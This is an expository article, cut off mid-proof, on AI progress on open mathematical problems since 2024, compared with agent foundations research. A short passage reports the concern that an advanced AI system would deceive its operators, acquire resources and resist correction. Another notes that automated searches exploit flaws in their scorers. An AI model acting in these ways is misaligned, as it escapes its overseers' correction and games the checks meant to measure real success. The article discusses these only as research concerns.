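# Open problems solved by AI since 2024, compared with the problems of agent foundations

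## What counts as a solved problem, and what agent foundations studies

An open problem is a question with no known published answer. Since 2024, AI systems have made progress on open problems in mathematics, first by improving numerical bounds and later by proving or refuting conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the solution shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded velocity in finite time.

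Agent foundations is a small branch of AI safety research. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about goal-directed systems, or agents, and hope the results will help others build powerful AI that stays safe. Many of the field's open problems still need a definition before anyone can state what a proof would have to establish. How much the recent AI results mean for such problems depends first on what people count as a solution.

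### Open problems, referees and Lean

A problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online database of more than a thousand questions left by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote a rule of thumb that "open" in the database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A problem that has been open for a long time is not necessarily difficult, either. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that many of the easier questions never had serious attention.

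Before publishing a proof, a journal editor usually sends it to one or more specialist referees, who judge whether the argument holds, whether the result is new and worth publishing, and whether a reader can follow it. A proof can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on another. In October 2026 the organizers of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions, asked thirty experts to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang and colleagues report that the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine problems on correctness, under a threshold that allowed small errors, and earned full marks for exposition on four.

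Lean is a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, with software that checks each step. Mathematicians call translating mathematics into such a language "formalization". *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the language, explains that every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. A component called the kernel does the final check. An author may leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, and one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

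The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious code, which may exploit bugs or quietly change what a notation means. It recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. A person first writes a challenge file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks whether the submitted file proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions and no unauthorized axioms. In its strictest mode, it checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

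Apart from unlikely failures such as a bug shared by all the kernels, the main remaining risk is that the person wrote the wrong statement. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove that x − 5 = 0 has six solutions, the numbers from 0 to 5, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. A checked proof guarantees only the statement as written. The same limit applies to any verifier, meaning any program or procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. People still have to judge whether the statement is the one they meant, and whether the result is new or important.

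### What "AI solved it" can mean

Sometimes the system has found a proof that was already in print. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how they located published solutions to ten problems on Bloom's list. This saves mathematicians from working on problems that are already solved, but it adds no new mathematics. A model can also produce a known solution without citing it, and then nobody can be sure whether it learned the argument in training.

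The solution to Problem 728 on Bloom's list is a new result obtained by known methods. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a forum member with a record of finding overlooked papers searched for an earlier solution and found none, although nobody can prove that none exists. The solution counts as autonomous because the mathematical ideas came from the AI, and people supplied only the problem and routine prompting. This classification doesn't measure how original the work was. Kevin Barreto, who helped to obtain the solution, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and Feng and colleagues, Barreto among them, see the influence of work by the mathematician Pomerance.

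It is harder to certify that an idea is new. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, solved Problem 1051 with an argument for which Feng and colleagues saw no obvious precedent. Even so, the argument seems to rest on the classical move of passing to the tail of a series and applying a test known as Mahler's criterion. Most new proofs recombine old parts, so experts have to judge how much of the combination is new. A search program can show that a technique is absent from a given library, but not that nobody has used it.

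Many results are joint work. People worked with AI to generalize the solution of Problem 1051, for example, and most of the added material came from that exchange. A single label doesn't show who chose the problem, repaired a definition, picked the promising line of attack or checked the literature, so Jiang and colleagues want authors to record each human intervention. By their count, a public register of AI work on Erdős problems listed 116 problems under human–AI collaboration on June 30, 2026, and 57 under AI alone with no comparable literature found. The register includes partial and mistaken attempts, so neither number is a count of solved problems.

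### Where agent foundations comes from

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, presented a research programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The programme had a main paper and six supporting papers. The name "agent foundations" dates from 2016, when the main paper was retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein worry that a system smarter than people would by default have reasons to acquire resources, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make an agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. They argue that testing alone is not enough, because a capable system will meet situations that no test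 covered, and that its builders also need to know precisely what problem it should solve and why it will solve it.

One item on their agenda, naturalized induction, is a problem that still needed a formal statement. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and is scored on how well it predicts the next bits. This assumes that the predictor sits outside the environment. A real AI system is part of the world, so it should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein had no definition of that set, of simplicity within it, or of the score. They therefore asked, "What, formally, is the induction problem" for such an agent? Vanessa Kosoy offered a theory in 2021, one of many later proposals on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page.

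The two authors also picked problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to AI. A system with incentives to deceive its programmers is a bad choice to design systems that tolerate programmers' errors. It is also risky to delegate a task before anyone understands it. A person who didn't know probability theory, for example, could ask a machine only for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would struggle to judge the answer. Knowing the theory would let them ask for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

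*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019, first posted online in November 2018) recasts these problems through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. It gives each program $q$ that could have produced its observations the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any of the computable environments it considers. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, she can rebuild herself, and there may be copies of her elsewhere.

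Emmy's situation gives rise to four groups of problems:

- Decision theory asks what it means for her to choose the best action. It includes logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a fixed program returned an output that it does not in fact return.
- Embedded world-models concern how an agent can reason about a world too large to fit in its head.
- Robust delegation concerns building a smarter successor that one can trust. Corrigibility belongs here: the property of an agent that accepts correction or shutdown and does not try to prevent or cause it.
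- Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

Demski and Garrabrant fear that developers will build powerful systems using basic concepts that already fail for Emmy. They do not expect a future system to cause harm because it is "bad at counterfactuals". They hope that better concepts would let developers analyze a system's internal properties and have grounds for confidence in its future behavior.

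### The dispute over experiments

Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field since 2022, describes the daily work in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). Altair informally describes optimization as something steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. To turn that into a definition, Altair keeps a list of test cases that a good definition should classify, including a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and a human being.

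Two years later Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that such work is not quite mathematics or science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, but agent foundations is about something in the real world. It also differs from science in that Altair feels no shortage of observations. Researchers instead lack understanding of facts they already have. The powerful agents in question do not exist yet, building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and current models do not display the phenomenon. Altair takes the theory of computation as an example to follow, because researchers there made progress on important questions without further experiments once they had the right definition.

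In a long reply to the essay, a self-described outsider to AI safety disputes nearly every step of its argument. The commenter argues that without experiments, nobody can tell a theory of agents from a self-consistent set of symbols that describes nothing. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not, and computation may be a rare case of an intuitive notion with a neat formal core. The commenter adds that humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like, so theories can be tested on them, and a theory that covers neither gives little reason for trust when the first very powerful systems arrive. An earlier reader made a related point in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, arguing that safety and capability must develop together and that even a primitive prototype greatly helps people think about safety.

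Another commenter defended the method by listing ideas that began with thinking rather than experiments, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. The critic answered that these ideas gained credibility when later experiments tested and corrected them. Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether assumptions match reality and would work out applications as soon as a theory made strong claims, but that after more than three years he has no such theory to test. This is a fair answer to the demand for experiments now, but a weaker response to the doubt about formalization, because years may pass before anyone learns whether agency has a neat core as computation does. Some related work does produce predictions. A third participant had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without extra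 training, and reported that they do.

### Four questions for comparing cases

Mathematical conjectures and the problems of agent foundations can be compared by asking the same things of each:

1. Was the statement fixed before work began?
2. How does anyone check an answer?
3. Was the method already in the literature?
4. What did the solver have to invent?

For example, the chess question "Does White have a forced mate in two from this position?" has a definite meaning once someone sets up the board. If a solver proposes a first move, and Black has thirty legal replies and White has thirty answers to each, a checker has to go through at most 900 lines. This way of checking is old, and the solver only has to find the move.

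In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess position dictates the next move, so only a thinking being could choose one. The rules of chess were well known, but Poe had no account of what it means to choose a good move, and so no way to check his argument. Claude Shannon gave such an account in 1950. The legal moves from a position, and from every position that follows, form a tree in which each complete path is a game won, lost or drawn. Working backwards from those results, and assuming that each side always makes its best move, shows which moves are good. No computer can build the whole tree, but the tree defines a good move, and programmers can judge their shortcuts against that definition.

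Soares and Fallenstein, who use this story, want a similar foundation for general intelligence. Work like Shannon's is theory-building, which means choosing the definitions, criteria and questions that make theorems worth proving. MIRI's researchers took one such step in 2016 with logical induction, a criterion for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

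Solving a problem that has already been stated can still require a new definition. Altair's essay presents Alan Turing's 1936 paper as an attempt to understand computation in order to build better computers. A reader objected that Turing was answering a question David Hilbert had already posed, which was whether some procedure can decide if any given statement of logic is provable. Turing had to define "procedure" before he could show that no such procedure exists.

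## Constructions, bounds and counterexamples that a computer can check

A construction is an explicit object, such as a set, a matrix or a polynomial map, whose existence settles or improves a result. Language models made some of their first progress on open problems by finding constructions. Finding one can take people decades, but a short program can often check it in seconds, so a system can make many bad guesses and discard them.

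### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the forerunner, FunSearch, in *Nature*, in December 2023. FunSearch does not ask a language model for the object itself. It asks for a program that builds the object, and it works in a loop:

1. People write a simple program that builds objects of the right kind, mark the part that may change, and write a scoring function that rates whatever the program builds.
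2. The system picks a few of the best programs so far and shows them to the language model, which writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores the result. Programs that crash or build something illegal drop out.
4. The surviving programs go into a database, and the best of them seed the next round.

The language model itself does not change during the search. Only the database gets better.

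FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has $n$ coordinates, all equal to 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic is modulo 3, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

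The researchers gave FunSearch a greedy program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. The model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities. One version built a cap set with 512 points. To check it, a computer goes through all 130,816 pairs of points, works out the third point on each pair's line, and confirms that this third point is not in the set. The researchers could also read the winning programs. In a related search, they noticed that one program treated the coordinates symmetrically, and they used the symmetry to narrow the next search. The narrower search raised the known lower bound on the factor by which cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

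AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in May 2025, runs the same loop as FunSearch with stronger models. It can edit whole files rather than one short function, optimize several scores at once, and work with thousands of samples instead of the millions FunSearch needed.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within them, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. For large $n \times n$ matrices, applying AlphaEvolve's scheme repeatedly to blocks lowers the number of steps from about $n^{2.807}$ with Strassen's method to about $n^{2.792}$, although mathematicians already had quite different methods with smaller exponents.

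Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with only 46 multiplications, but it works only when the entries can be multiplied in any order and one can divide by 2. Order matters when the entries are themselves matrices, so Waksman's method cannot be applied to blocks in the same way. Within weeks of the AlphaEvolve announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic also published a 48-multiplication scheme that avoids complex numbers.

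The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. In dimension 11, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. It gave a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, in which the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the greatest distance from any point to the origin. Anyone can check that condition with exact arithmetic, and it guarantees a valid arrangement of spheres. An example like this is enough to prove a lower bound, but ruling out 594 would require an argument about all possible arrangements.

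Some of AlphaEvolve's records lasted only days. For a problem about the sums and differences of sets of integers, it raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.17305 with an explicitly described set far too large to write out.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result in about 75 percent of them, improved on it in about 20 percent, and fell short in the rest. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner then ran a larger study of 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, with similar results. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rediscovered the best known solutions across a broad collection of problems and improved on them in several cases. For some problems, the system also turned answers for a few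 sizes into a formula for every size. It did poorly at designing weights for estimates about prime numbers, where Tao reported that it made little use of the number theory even when experts gave it hints.

Georgiev and colleagues also warn that the search exploits mistakes in the scoring function. If a curve has to stay above zero everywhere but the scorer tests it only at a thousand sample points, the search may well produce a curve that gets an excellent score but dips below zero between those points. People have to repair the scorer and run the search again, so they contribute more than the problem statement.

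Liu (2026) observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that these systems work best when the objective is a number that a program can compute, and that they search a narrow space fixed in advance. The two results from the summer of 2026 are also objects that a computer can check, but nobody outside the teams knows whether a loop like AlphaEvolve's produced them.

### The missing Hadamard matrices

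A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places. Multiplying two such rows entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives zero. Here is one of order 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+\\+&-&+&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

Beyond orders 1 and 2, a Hadamard matrix can exist only if its order is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest open order was 268 in 1977. Sawade settled that case in 1985, and 428 became the smallest open order. After Kharaghani and Tayfeh-Rezaie constructed a matrix of order 428, the smallest open order was 668 for about twenty years.

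On August 12, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two colleagues, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, announced matrices of order 668 and of the eleven other missing orders below 2000. They credited Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as part of the team. The announcement consists of one long string of signs and a short program that assembles the matrices from it. Checking the matrix of order 668 requires comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which is easy for a computer. Egan and colleagues verified all twelve matrices.

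The announcement did not explain how the team had found them, so Egan and colleagues worked backwards from the structure. A matrix of order 668 has 446,224 entries, but the main part of this one consists of blocks built from only four sequences of 166 signs each. Within each basic block, every row is the previous row shifted by one place. A border four entries wide brings the order to $4 \times 166 + 4 = 668$.

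For a sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{165}$ and a shift $s$, define

$$P_a(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{165} a_i\,a_{i+s},$$

where the index starts again at 0 after 165. This number records how well the sequence matches a shifted copy of itself. The four sequences have to satisfy

$$P_a(s)+P_b(s)+P_c(s)+P_d(s)=-4$$

for every shift except zero. Two rows from the same band of blocks have identical border entries, which contribute +4, and so the total is zero as required. The arrangement of the blocks takes care of rows from different bands. What remains is to choose 664 signs that satisfy 83 separate equations, because shifting by $s$ and by $166-s$ gives the same sum. Trying all $2^{664}$ choices is out of the question.

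The general approach was in the literature, and specialists knew what kind of object they needed but could not find one. Goethals and Seidel had devised the block arrangement decades earlier, and Best, Đoković, Kharaghani and Ramp had pointed out that certain other sequences would give orders 668 and 716.

For five of the twelve orders, Egan and colleagues found a clue to how the search was done. The sequences there have unusually flat frequency spectra, meaning that no periodic pattern stands out. Under a simple statistical model, at most one in $2^{57}$ solutions with the same symmetry would be that flat by chance, so the team that found the sequences probably searched only among flat ones. The sequences at orders 668 and 716 are not unusually flat and lack the symmetry that shrinks the search at other orders. How the team found those two is still unclear, though it may have used a new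 search idea, a great deal of computing power, or both.

The general conjecture remains open. Egan and colleagues constructed matrices for 16 more orders while preparing their paper, and they list 95 orders up to 10,000 for which no such matrix is known, the smallest being 2396.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is one-to-one in a small neighbourhood. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, is that every polynomial map over the complex numbers whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The conjecture would imply that no such map sends two different points to the same place.

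On July 19, 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions:

$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

The collision is easy to check by hand. At $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ every term with a factor of $x$ or $y$ vanishes, which leaves $F=(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. At $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ we have $xy=-\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$. Then

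$$\begin{aligned}F_1&=-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14\\F_2&=-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0\\F_3&=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0\end{aligned}$$

The two points share an image. A third point, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, lands there as well.

A computer algebra system can expand the determinant directly, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that do so. There is also a way to see why everything cancels, which Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, sets out, following an explanation by David Speyer. Write

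$$u=1+xy,\qquad \gamma=2-3xy-x^2z,\qquad w=\gamma u,$$

and then

$$C=x\gamma,\qquad P=-3w^2+4w+2\gamma,\qquad Q=-w^3+w^2+\gamma w.$$

With these definitions $F_3=C$, $F_2=P/C$ and $F_1=Q/C^2$. One can therefore reach $F$ in five steps. Each step multiplies the determinant by a factor:

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| $(x,y,z)\to(x,\,xy,\,x^2z)$ | $x^3$ |
| $\to(x,\gamma,u)$ | $1$ |
| $\to(x,\gamma,w)$ | $\gamma$ |
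| $\to(C,P,Q)$ | $2\gamma^2$ |
| $\to(C,\,P/C,\,Q/C^2)$ | $1/(x^3\gamma^3)$ |

The product is 2. The last step lists the components of $F$ in reverse order, and putting them back changes the sign, so the determinant is −2. This calculation works only where $x$ and $\gamma$ are both nonzero, but the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 at all those points, it equals −2 everywhere.

The same variables show why points collide. Suppose we know the target, and hence $C$, $P$ and $Q$, and want to find the points that map to it. Eliminating $\gamma$ leaves

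$$w^3-2w^2+Pw-2Q=0.$$

A typical cubic has three different roots, and each root leads back to a different starting point. In Speyer's picture, $(P,Q)$ is a point in a plane that contains a certain curve, and the three roots correspond to three tangent lines of the curve that pass through the point. When $(P,Q)$ lies on the curve, two of these lines merge, which would normally make the determinant zero. Dividing by powers of $C$ removes those places by sending them to infinity.

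One can extend the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Gao also constructs examples in four and five dimensions that do not come from a three-dimensional map in this way. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, which Liu notes is the case experts mostly care about.

### How the map was found, and what it explains

Little is public about how the map was found. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes a post in which Alpöge thanks Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. Formal checks followed almost at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable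 to Lean, and mention a Lean version from the same day. These checks establish that the map does what Alpöge said, but not how much of the idea came from the model.

Blind search is unlikely to have produced the counterexample. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the determinant of a map of degree seven could have degree 18. More than a thousand coefficients would have to vanish, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Either the model found some structure that makes the unwanted coefficients cancel, or it searched within a family of maps that already had that structure.

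Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found the map. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the standard observation that if a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can factor into simpler polynomials. He therefore looks for a map with constant Jacobian determinant and a component that does factor. He picks $x+x^2y+x^3z=x(1+xy+x^2z)$ as that component and assumes that the other two contain $z$ only to the first power. The determinant then has the form $A z^2+Bz+D$, where $A$, $B$ and $D$ involve only $x$ and $y$. He makes $A$ and then $B$ vanish, taking the simplest option wherever there is a choice, and finally makes $D$ constant. This last step requires the one remaining number $\lambda$ to satisfy $9\lambda^2+12\lambda+4=0$, which gives $\lambda=-\tfrac23$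 and essentially Alpöge's map.

The derivation uses only calculus and algebra, so the counterexample did not require new theory. But the derivation does not show that people were close to finding the counterexample, because van den Essen chose his starting polynomial after seeing Alpöge's map and after a former student remarked on its third component. He writes that he had at first thought a related extension "too much to hope for".

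Mathematicians disagreed about how important the result was. In the Smithsonian article, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London calls the conjecture probably the biggest in which AI had played a significant role up to then. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University replies, in effect, that one counterexample mostly shows how many polynomials there are, and that people wanted the problem solved for what they would learn from the solution. Mathew similarly told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that one can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

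Mathematicians supplied much of that story within four days. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on July 20, Tao posted his explanation on July 21, and Speyer's followed on July 23. Tao's version multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so there are three ways to reach the same product. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step, in which a complicated-looking space turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space. The original counterexample was checked before it was understood, and the understanding came mostly from people, some of whom used AI to help.

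### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Single results do not show how often AI succeeds, because failed attempts rarely become public. The research organization Epoch AI wanted a fixed list of problems to measure against, and its *FrontierMath* announcement introduced the first 14, all of which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed that the best-placed person would need from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of success. In early trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but made little progress on the actual problems and sometimes stopped trying after identifying a problem as open.

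Each problem comes with a verifier that can check a proposed solution on an ordinary computer. Some problems ask for a single object, such as a polynomial with a certain symmetry. Others ask for a method that works for every whole number. For these, the verifier runs the method on numbers that have no known answer and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence that the method works in general, but no finite test can prove that it does.

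There is no percentage score for comparing models. Once someone publishes a solution, later systems can look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem and records who solved it. The list had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026. In August Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI, and will change the label if people turn out to have supplied much of the core idea. The same month it credited humans with the polynomial for the symmetry group $M_{23}$, which its contributors had rated a major advance. AI had taken part, but one member of the team said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and machine contributions. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for results that people would probably not have reached without AI, and relabeled several problems.

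Epoch AI acknowledges that progress on its list may not carry over to the rest of mathematics, because checkable problems tend to be concrete and may not require building theory. It also leaves out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, since we would learn nothing about an AI from its failure to find one. That rule would have excluded a search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for as long as most mathematicians believed it. As of July 2026, Epoch AI judged on its *About FrontierMath* page that even the most impressive AI results, including a construction about unit distances in the plane, had used known techniques.

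A verifier returns yes or no, but a search usually needs a finer score that measures progress. For cap sets, the size of a valid set can serve as that score, because a larger valid set is a better answer. For Hadamard matrices, a program could count how many pairs of rows fail the test, but a matrix with even one failing pair does not solve the problem.

A computer can check an answer only after someone has defined what a good answer is. Keller did this for the Jacobian conjecture when he posed his question, 87 years before anyone had a counterexample to test. A researcher who is still looking for the right definition can't yet program such a test.

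A computer may be unable to check a solution reliably even when the problem is precise. One of the original 14 problems on Epoch AI's list asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. Topologists know what such an algorithm has to do, and contributors rated the problem a potential breakthrough. Epoch AI dropped it from the list in July 2026 after concluding that the verifier was not reliable enough at identifying a correct solution.

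## The Erdős problems: old solutions found, misread statements and new proofs

Most of Paul Erdős's questions ask for a proof about all numbers, sets or graphs of some kind. A careful reader or a proof checker has to check such a proof, whereas a program can test a matrix or a polynomial map. Thomas Bloom's database gathers many of these questions, so researchers can measure how often AI succeeds as well as list its successes.

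### Thomas Bloom's list

Bloom began the list in early 2023 for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he put a couple of hundred problems online, on a site whose code ChatGPT had written, and thought perhaps nobody else would look at it. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. He hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. By August 2026 the list contained 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

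"Open" on this site means only that nobody has pointed out a published solution, and a paper that answers one of Erdős's questions may never mention Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", some of which had been solved years earlier.

### The announcement of October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT to check the literature. He typed in Problem 339, and it gave him a reference to a solution. Scientific American reports that he then worked with Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. They found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. The ten problems in the GPT-5 science paper are 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (its second part), 903, 1043 and 1079.

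In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*, 2026). GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The science paper, published the following month, correctly presents the ten as literature search. It also describes a new result on Problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke proved for all sufficiently large cases with help from GPT-5.

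Literature lookups are still useful, because keyword search often misses a result when its author used different terms or did not realize that it answered a known question. Google's Gemini, for example, found the answer to Problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Lookups also make later measurements of models' ability more accurate, because a model can appear to solve a problem wrongly listed as "open" by remembering the published answer.

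People who were trying to be careful also missed earlier papers. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

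### Problem 728

Ten days later, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 728. Erdős had asked how much $a+b$ can exceed $n$ if

$$a!\,b! \quad\text{divides}\quad n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

The excess is $k=a+b-n$. The statement on the site was vague about which values of $a$ and $b$ were allowed, and some choices make the question trivial, which Erdős presumably didn't intend. For example, if $b=n$, then $k=a$, both sides equal $a!\,n!$, and $k$ can be as large as we like.

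GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument settled one reading of the question. The forum's participants worked out what they thought Erdős had meant and agreed to count the argument as a partial result. On January 5, 2026, Barreto asked the model to extend the argument to the version they had agreed on. It produced a new argument, which Aristotle turned into a Lean proof by the next day. The final theorem requires $a$ and $b$ to lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$, which excludes the trivial choice. For any constants $0<C_1<C_2$, it gives infinitely many solutions in which $k$ lies between $C_1\log n$ and $C_2\log n$.

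The proof, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* sets it out, goes like this:

1. Choose $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$. Dividing both sides by $m!\,m!\,k!$ turns the condition into
$$\binom{m+k}{k}\quad\text{divides}\quad\binom{2m}{m}.$$
For $m=5$ and $k=2$ this is true, because 21 divides 252. For $m=4$ and $k=2$ it is false, because 15 does not divide 70.

2. Treat each prime $p$ separately. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when one adds $m$ to itself in base $p$. In base 3 the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so 3 does not divide 70. The number 5 is written 12, and doubling it produces two carries, so 9 divides 252.

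3. On the other side, $\binom{m+k}{k}$ is the product $(m+1)(m+2)\cdots(m+k)$ divided by $k!$. The division cancels so many factors of $p$ that the number left is at most the number in some single one of $m+1,\dots,m+k$. It is therefore enough for $m$ to have at least that many carries.

4. If $p$ is larger than $2k$, this is automatic. Suppose $p^J$ divides $m+i$ for some $i\le k$. Then $m$ lies just below a multiple of $p^J$, so its last $J$ digits in base $p$ are all more than half of $p$, and each of them forces a carry.

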